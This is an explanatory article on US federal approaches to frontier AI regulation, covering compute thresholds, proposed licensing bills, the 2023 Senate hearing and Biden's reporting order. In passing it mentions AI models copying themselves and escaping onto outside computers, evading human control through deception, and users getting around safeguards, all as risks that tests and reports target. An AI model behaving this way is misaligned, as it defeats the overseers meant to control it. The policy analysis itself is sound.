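# Federal regulation of frontier AI in the United States: licensing, testing, pacing and light-touch approaches

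## The policy options and who in Washington can impose them

Federal regulation of frontier AI covers the rules, proposals and informal arrangements the government uses to try to control the risks of the most capable AI models. Congress has passed no general law on these models. Since 2023, two presidents have dealt with them through executive orders and older statutes written for other purposes, while members of Congress have drafted bills that range from audits to bans. The dispute is over whether a company should need permission to build or release a model, whether the government should test it first, whether anyone should slow development, and whether existing laws are enough.

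A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on standard benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites that definition and proposes a similar one that covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. According to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

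Definitions like these are awkward to enforce. A company cannot know before training a model how the model will rank against its rivals, and a regulator who waits for the ranking can no longer act early. Lawmakers therefore tend to use a measurable stand-in, such as a developer's revenue, spending or, most often, computing power.

### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

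President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set the reporting threshold for AI models at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs reach only part of the theoretical maximum. The European Union set its own threshold at 10^25 operations, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

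*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three practical advantages of thresholds based on training compute: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to check it. A high threshold also exempts small developers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs at the time, and each did so once or twice a year.

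The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the effort that went into a model, not the harm the model can do. The California report advises against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how a company distributes a model or who adopts it, and partly because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Ansari adds that developers can now increase a model's ability after training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take 10^24 in another that does more computing when people use it. He offers no measurement for that ratio, but a shift in that direction could still leave a dangerous model well below the threshold.

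The alternative is to measure the dangerous ability itself. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does this by defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Such a test comes closer to measuring the danger, but nobody can run it on a model that does not yet exist, so it is of little use to a rule that applies before training.

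### One model under four policies

Suppose an American company plans to start training the one-trillion-parameter model described above in March and to release it in December. The following spring, a criminal uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shuts down the hospital's network. Each policy would apply to the company at a different point in this timeline.

Under licensing, the company needs the government's permission before it builds or releases the model. Legislators can require that permission at several points. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring it before training, before the company publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can run and alter), and before it opens an API, which lets customers query the model while the company keeps the weights. The paper models this approach on the Federal Aviation Administration,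 the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A licence to develop would stop the company from starting training in March until it had given officials a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model will not do unacceptable harm). A licence to deploy would let training go ahead but hold up the December release.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says the deployment licence more closely matches how governments treat other risky activities, but questions whether it is enough. Before release, thieves can steal a model, and companies use their models internally and show them to paid testers. In the example, the hospital attack could come from a stolen copy in October, while the company's licence application was still pending.

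Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before release. The company gives testers a nearly finished model for red-teaming, which Biden's order defined as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. For example, testers might check whether the model can break into the kind of software hospitals run, and whether a user can coax it past its refusals. The test itself only produces information. If testing is voluntary, the company can decline it or release the model regardless of the result. If a statute requires the test but attaches no consequence to failure, the company can still release a model that fails. If officials can block a release because of the result, the test is part of a licence, and much of the argument over the Trump administration's arrangements in 2026 is about whether they amounted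 to licensing.

A pacing requirement slows, caps, pauses or forbids the development of more capable models. A cap at 10^26 operations would rule out the March training run whatever precautions the company offered, and a two-year pause would delay it. An applicant for a licence, by contrast, can succeed by showing that its model is safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international mechanism for pausing AI development, prefers a compute trigger to one based on tests because no evaluation can account for every risk of an advanced system. It would still use test results to adjust the threshold over time. The objection from the previous pages applies even more strongly here, since a cap based on a poor measure of danger will stop some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

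Light-touch regulation places few or no new binding duties on developers and relies on voluntary commitments and existing law. The Trump administration calls this a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", a phrase quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation*. The company in the example would owe the federal government nothing in March or December beyond what it had promised. Such promises can be fairly specific. Signatories of a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After the attack, prosecutors could charge the criminal under ordinary computer-crime law, and regulators could pursue the company if it had misled customers about its safeguards.

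### Acting before harm and after it

Licences, compulsory tests and caps apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. They can prevent the hospital attack, but they impose cost and delay on every model they cover, including harmless ones, and they depend on officials recognising a dangerous model in advance. Criminal prosecution and lawsuits come after the damage, so courts judge a real event instead of a forecast, and a careful company pays little. But the threat of punishment deters only people whom a court can reach and who have something to lose. The hospital's attacker may live abroad, the losses may exceed what the company could pay, and no court can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them.

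Many rules fall in between. A statute might require the company to test its model in November and fine it in January for skipping the test, even if no harm had occurred. Such a statute imposes a duty before any harm, although the penalty follows the breach, as *Frontier AI Regulation* observes of supervisory enforcement in general. Incident reporting, a duty or promise to tell the government when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, starts only after something has gone wrong, but it is valuable because it can prevent another incident.

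### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that an order is not a statute and generally cannot preempt (override) state law, though Congress can. An order also does not bind the public by itself. Tech Policy Press points out in *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission must still stay within the laws Congress has passed when they act on an order. So a president can tell agencies to write standards, offer companies voluntary testing, or prioritise certain prosecutions, but to compel a private company he needs a statute that already gives him that power.

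Presidents therefore rely on old statutes. Biden based his reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, and his proposed rules for cloud-computing providers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Scholars at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the text of the Defense Production Act did not authorise specific provisions of Biden's order, and that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises. The next president can also drop policies made this way, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025.

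A general licence for AI models would require an act of Congress. Agencies can license aircraft, drugs and reactors because Congress passed laws that forbid the activity without approval and name the body that grants it. No such law exists for AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined one, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, but it remained a proposal. A licensing statute might also face a First Amendment challenge on the theory that a model's output is speech, although *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licence with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive.

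Trump's order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), reads it as letting developers stay out of the voluntary scheme without legal penalty and giving officials no power to delay a launch. Fenwick adds that the government's importance as a customer may make the scheme less voluntary than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, argues that Trump took control of releases anyway, "without any explicit statutory authority", by pairing the scheme with export controls that took two Anthropic models out of public use that June. Export law does let the government require a licence for a particular item, but that power concerns what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals.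 Using it to require permits for every domestic release would be much easier to contest.

### The agencies

The Commerce Department houses more of the relevant offices than any other department. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and testing guidance, which are voluntary unless another law makes them compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that it has changed its name twice, most recently to CAISSI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control arm, can refuse permission, which NIST and CAISI cannot. It decides which chips and other sensitive technology companies may send abroad and to whom.

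The June 2026 order brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, into AI policy. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act against a company that misdescribes its safety measures, but it has no power to approve a model. In December 2025 Trump asked its chair to explain how the ban applies to AI models, as Mondaq reported in *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*. The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, and the June 2026 order directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers.

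### Congress and the balance of power

In Congress, bills on AI pass first through committees, which also hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The Senate Commerce Committee handles much of AI policy, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, is in line to chair it, according to the National Law Review (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles similar issues. The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees oversee export controls, and the armed services committees write the annual defence bill, to which members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Some Democrats want a single committee for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

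Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and take control in January. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes Trump's promise to become "Mr. Veto". Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are 11 short of that in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. Subpoenas need neither a supermajority nor the president's signature, so the election's first effect on AI companies will probably be hearings.

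The table's seat counts for the new Congress come from Lau and colleagues, who reported them on December 1, 2026. The Senate figure for the outgoing Congress comes from Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Democratic Senate totals include allied independents.

| Period | White House | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 3, 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican | Democratic |
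| January 3 to 20, 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican | Republican |
| January 20, 2025 to January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Republican, narrowly | Republican, 53–47 at the election |
| From January 2027, after the vote of November 3, 2026 | Donald Trump, Republican, until January 2029 | Democratic, at least 259–173 | Democratic, 56–44 |

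## The case for a federal licence to build or release frontier models

The push in Congress for a federal licence began at a hearing on May 16, 2023. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican, questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In his opening statement, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability, according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

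When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specifics, Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Each model would have to pass set tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would check the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for the far more powerful systems he expected later, and that the models of 2023 didn't need it.

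Marcus argued that somebody outside a company should review a product before it reaches 100 million people. Companies could still try a model on one million or ten million people to find problems early. He didn't trust them to hold back on their own, and cited Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft kept on the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. He added that OpenAI had begun with a promise to work free of financial pressure but now depended largely on Microsoft. The conditions of a licence would still bind new owners or managers who abandoned a promise like that.

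Several senators had social media in mind. Durbin recalled that Congress had helped young internet companies through Section 230, which shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and he disliked the result. Peter Welch had concluded that Congress can't keep up with technology and needs a standing body to do it, like the commissions it created for the railroads and Wall Street. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could revoke licences, because he thought a company that could lose its business would have a strong reason to behave. The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

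IBM's Montgomery disagreed, and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses, such as hiring or elections, rather than the underlying technology. When Graham questioned her, she opposed a new agency but conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses doesn't identify which models to worry about. That is a good argument for looking at the model itself, but it leaves open whether the government should have to approve it.

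### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his main model, and Trump administration officials revived the analogy in May 2026 when they talked of an "FDA for AI". He wanted developers to make a safety case showing that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists to review it. The comparison works well on the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective even when nobody fully understands how it acts in the body, and large AI models are opaque in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill that would license auditors rather than models, similarly defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

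The comparison is weaker on what the reviewer examines. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, after trials in patients with that condition. A general-purpose model has no equivalent stated use. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, which outsiders built a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. The software gave models like ChatGPT access to the internet and to source code. A reviewer who had examined only ChatGPT would have missed the risk that worried him. Partly for this reason, he wanted monitoring after release, with power to recall a product.

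Legal scholars have used the aircraft analogy more than the senators have. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a design, and the manufacturer can then build many aircraft to it, much as every customer of an AI developer uses a copy of the same model. But the agency judges designs against engineering standards developed over decades of accident investigations, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Booker preferred to compare AI to cars, which several federal agencies regulate. But American carmakers certify the crash safety of their own vehicles, and the government checks them and orders recalls afterwards, so his example supports having a regulator more than it supports requiring a licence.

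Graham and Welch chose nuclear power as their precedent. Few companies can build a reactor or train a frontier model, both cost a great deal, and an accident could hurt people who had no say in the project. Both also depend on an input that governments can track. Altman pointed to the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors as reasons why an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work for AI. But a reactor stays where its owner built it, so a regulator who revokes the licence can shut it down, while nobody can shut down a model whose weights have been published. Nuclear licensing is therefore a better precedent for controlling who trains a model than for controlling what happens after release.

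### From the licence to a veto

In May 2023 Hawley was not yet persuaded that a licensing agency would work, because he said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are meant to watch. He proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law leaves gaps. In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that combined licensing with lawsuits. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and those companies would have to test models before release and report incidents. People harmed by AI could also sue, and AI companies would not have Section 230 protection. The framework included no statutory text on how the body would decide licence applications.

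Two later Senate bills provided legislative text, but both proposed requirements short of a full licence. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025.

| | Romney bill, 2024 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
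|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who trains, fine-tunes or creates a covered model and wants to release it | Anyone who produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, general-purpose or specialised in weapons-related or cyber fields, and accessible to US users | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Who decides | A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | The secretary of energy, through a new evaluation programme |
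| Test | Whether the developer has sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | None to pass; the developer must take part and hand over what the secretary requests |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |

Under Romney's bill, the office would design an evaluation and the developer would run it, which is why FedScoop called it a "take-home test". The developer would then send the office written notice and the results. The evaluation starts from a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without the model. In the earlier example of a criminal who attacks a hospital, the office would want to know how much more the criminal could do with the model.

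The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days and report on within five more. To be sure of an answer before a December 1 release, the company in the example would need the office to accept its notice by August 28. If the office refused, it would have to explain why. The company could then request a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, each with its own 90-day limit, which could delay the release into March.

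This procedure is a veto rather than a licence. The bill forbids the release of a model that the office has prohibited, so a company could release a model if the office never opened a review. The bill also doesn't expressly make a company wait for a review to finish, although the secretary could write rules on timing. The ban covers only release outside the developer's custody. A developer would need no approval to train a model or use it internally, but it would have to follow federal standards on red-teaming and cybersecurity while the model stayed inside the company.

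In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy praised the measure as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. Its sponsors introduced it only two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar a developer from releasing a covered system unless it joined the Energy Department's programme and provided its code, training data and weights on request. The department would run classified tests and report the results to the developer. A company that cooperated fully could then release a model even if it had done badly on every test. But the bill sets no deadline for testing and doesn't define participation, so the energy secretary could delay a release by declaring a company's participation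 incomplete, without finding the model dangerous.

Chemical Facility Security News noted in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but argued that, for developers, compulsory disclosure with heavy fines makes it "a de facto regulatory scheme". Hawley justified the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) by saying that the risks of new AI systems were growing "unchecked and underreported".

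Congress would decide later whether to create a real licence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An advocacy group's op-ed in Fortune (2026) still treated the bill as under consideration in August, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

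### A charter for the company

After the November 2026 election, a bank-style federal charter for AI firms entered the discussion as a different kind of permission. The National Law Review lists it among Democrats' proposals, but does not attribute it to any particular member of Congress, and reports that Democrats disagree over licensing and chartering.

A federal regulator charters national banks, and examiners inspect each bank's books and management for as long as it operates. They can order changes, and in the worst case the regulator can close the bank. A similar charter for AI would license the company instead of each model. Examiners inside the company could watch models in training and in internal use, which the release rules of the two Senate bills don't cover. The company could also release a new model without waiting up to 90 days for a review.

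The banking precedent also has drawbacks. Bank examiners have established measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, but AI examiners would have to develop their own. New bank charters have been rare since the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that start-ups could struggle to get AI licences. A national bank charter also overrides some state law, which fits poorly with most Democratic proposals. According to the National Law Review, these treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

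Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Capture and delay

OpenAI, the company calling most prominently for a licence in 2023, was also among the most likely to get one. Marcus warned the hearing that heavy rules could keep out small competitors while achieving little else, and Altman also named the burden on smaller companies as a danger. Companies can also capture a regulator by influencing who staffs it. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

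Advocates answer that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Altman told the hearing that pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups, researchers and open-source developers should face lighter rules. The 2024 bill includes a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

The definitions in the two bills don't fully achieve this. Romney's covers anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold, and Hawley and Blumenthal's covers anyone who substantially modifies one. A ten-person company that adapted a large open model and sold access to it could face the same duties as the company that spent heavily to train it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more developers, and neither agency could raise it on its own. The commerce secretary could only recommend a change, and the energy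 secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress.

Blumenthal favoured regulation but said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He thought one could name five failures for every success in government regulation. Senator Chris Coons said existing regulators lacked the resources and powers they needed.

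The 2024 bill's deadlines and staffing provisions are meant to address this. The bill would let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, borrow experts from other agencies for at least a year, and would authorise a budget of $50 million. One company paying the maximum civil fine would cover that sum in 50 days. The 2025 bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News points out, although its testing programme is more ambitious.

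Among advocates, Marcus wanted a dedicated cabinet-level agency because he thought the field moved too fast for officials who deal with it part-time. Advocates can also argue that the government may intervene whether or not Congress passes a licensing law. In June 2026, it used a power designed for trade to demand that Anthropic obtain an export licence. A licensing law could set the deadline, the grounds for refusal and the route of appeal in advance.

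### What the examiner would measure

A licence needs a standard, and in 2023 nobody could say what a safe model was. Part of the problem, Marcus explained, was that companies often keep their training data secret. Testers need to know what is in it because they want to see how a model handles new situations. If the test questions, or similar ones, were in the training data, a good score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. He also said that developers didn't know how to build a system that understands harm in the full sense of the word. Instead, they label examples of harmful requests and hope the model recognises similar ones.

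A general standard would be hard to write. At the hearing, senators and witnesses raised concerns about job losses, election misinformation, bad medical advice, privacy, copyright and manipulation. No single test covers all of these, and people disagree about how much of each harm is too much.

Romney's bill is easier to defend here because it limits the office to five kinds of risk and compares the model with a baseline. Testers could, for example, give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. The bill sets no numerical threshold for the difference between them. Its standard is whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk, a phrase the office would have to define in its scoring rubrics.

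Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would collect evidence first and leave the standard for later. That order is reasonable, but the bill's definitions would make the evidence hard to use. Its adverse incidents include a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which a laboratory test can hardly detect. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", a term defined broadly enough to cover a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one.

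### Open weights and free speech

Both bills count the publication of an open-source model as a release. Prior permission offers the most safety benefit for these releases, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to strip out the safeguards. But a licence would also be hardest on open developers. They can't promise to monitor users or cut off an abuser, so they would find it much harder to make a safety case than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. In 2023 Altman proposed exempting less capable models, which would protect most open-source work but not open models at the frontier.

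Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. The 2024 bill covers any sufficiently large model that people in the United States can use, including, on paper, Chinese models. But American officials can do little to enforce the rule once a laboratory in China has put its model's weights online. Durbin raised the problem at the hearing, and Graham told Altman that no scheme would be quite right unless it addressed China. Altman replied that the United States could use its influence over chips to set international standards. The 2024 bill takes a step in that direction by requiring sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of their foreign customers.

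The First Amendment objection draws on American courts' distrust of any rule that makes a speaker get official approval first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to require approval for films only if the censor decides quickly, goes to court to defend a refusal, and bears the burden of proof there. In 1999, a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, striking down export licences for encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding.

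Advocates reply that a licence covering weapons and computer attacks regulates what a model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. This argument fits Romney's bill, which lists five risks, far better than it fits some proposals from 2023. Altman suggested that year that a model should need a licence if it could persuade people or influence their beliefs. A regulator applying that test would come close to judging speech by its effect on an audience.

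The 2024 bill's procedures could still be a legal problem. The bill provides deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to the commerce secretary, but it does not guarantee a quick ruling from a judge. If a court decided that releasing a model was protected speech, Congress would probably have to add that guarantee.

### Advocates who changed course

Altman's reversal is the best known. On May 8, 2025, almost two years after he asked for a licensing agency, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous. OpenAI still supported some federal rules, and on June 2, 2026, it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

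In May 2023 Hawley was sceptical of creating any new agency, but by September he had co-written a licensing framework. The bill he and Blumenthal introduced two years later kept compulsory testing and left the decision on licensing to a future Congress.

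## The Biden administration: mandatory reports and voluntary tests

While senators debated licences in 2023, the Biden administration worked on measures that didn't need a vote in Congress. It began with voluntary commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to on July 21, 2023. Eight more companies joined on September 12. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order.

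The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). They also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, develop a way to watermark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their systems' abilities and limitations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The red-teaming commitment did not specify any test result that would require a company to hold back a model.

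Officials justified the reports and tests mainly by the government's need for information. The Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that it wanted "the most accurate, up-to-date information" when it made policy on the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the department's new AI Safety Institute, also argued that "safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Neither statement compares reporting with licensing. The administration probably chose reporting because Biden could demand information under an existing statute but would have needed Congress to create a general licence.

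### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards still met the definition, which is sensible because users can often get around safeguards.

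The order used computing power as a temporary substitute for this definition. The commerce secretary was to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, the threshold was 10^26 training operations in general and 10^23 for biological models. Biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed most of them.

Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft and hacking. They also had to report red-team results and any steps they had taken in response. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.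 Read literally, this interim rule required no test results from a company that had run no such tests.

Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power. A separate provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September, BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

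### A model just above the threshold

By the earlier rule of thumb, training a model with 600 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations, 8 percent over the threshold. With 25 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, and the company would not have to report the model. A biological model with 20 billion parameters and one trillion tokens would cross the lower threshold with 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about 0.11 percent of the first model's total.

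Suppose the company wants to start training the larger model in March and release it in December. Under the proposed rule, it would email BIS by January 15, because each quarterly notice would have to cover training planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. Further notices would be due in April, July and October.

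Suppose that in late November the company's testers find that the model can guide a novice through part of the work of making a pathogen. The next scheduled notice is due on January 15, about a month after the release. BIS might hear sooner if it had questions outstanding, but the proposal would not have required the company to report such a result before releasing the model or to wait for a reply.

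Even a prompt report would have given BIS no power to stop the release. According to the proposal, the government would use bad results to decide whether to invest in the defence industry, counteract a dangerous capability, or make sure safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. Officials could presumably also have warned other agencies or pressed the company in private. The department had separate powers under export law, which it used in January 2025 to issue a rule on sending model weights abroad.

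### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. This power explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS had already used it to survey other industries about matters such as production, supply chains and finances.

The Mercatus Center scholars mentioned earlier thought Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and past uses, turning a law meant to keep the military supplied into a way to supervise commercial software.

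BIS answered by treating AI models as part of the military's supply chain. It wrote in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. The government therefore had to know who was building these models and whether it might need to encourage their development. It also had to know whether the models were reliable, since one that fails unpredictably inside a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The defence industry also had to prepare for adversaries who used such models.

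This reasoning is strongest for the questions about who is training which models and how well they guard them, which resemble an ordinary industrial survey. It is weaker for the tests of whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself. To justify those, BIS had to rely on the last step, preparing for hostile use, which would cover almost any dangerous technology. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which helps the administration's case. But the argument supports collecting information, and using the same power to ban a model's release would have been much harder to justify.

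### How heavy was the burden?

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a trivial amount of work for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and the company could continue training while it prepared its reports.

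The rule's computing thresholds drew more serious objections than its paperwork did. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticised them in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). In the example above, a modest cut in training data would remove the reporting duty without necessarily making the model safer. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights judged the capability benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The Biden administration defended the thresholds by saying that the commerce secretary could revise them as the technology changed.

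Companies also had reason to worry that the information they reported could leak. The reports would have put several leading developers' training plans, security measures and known weaknesses in one government office. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The act's confidentiality rules restrict disclosure but don't protect against hacking.

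Some critics feared that reporting would lead to heavier regulation, and the order gave them some reason to. It told officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines compulsory, in whole or in part, for owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also said that companies using AI must still meet their existing legal obligations. Neither provision required a licence for a frontier model.

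### The first government tests

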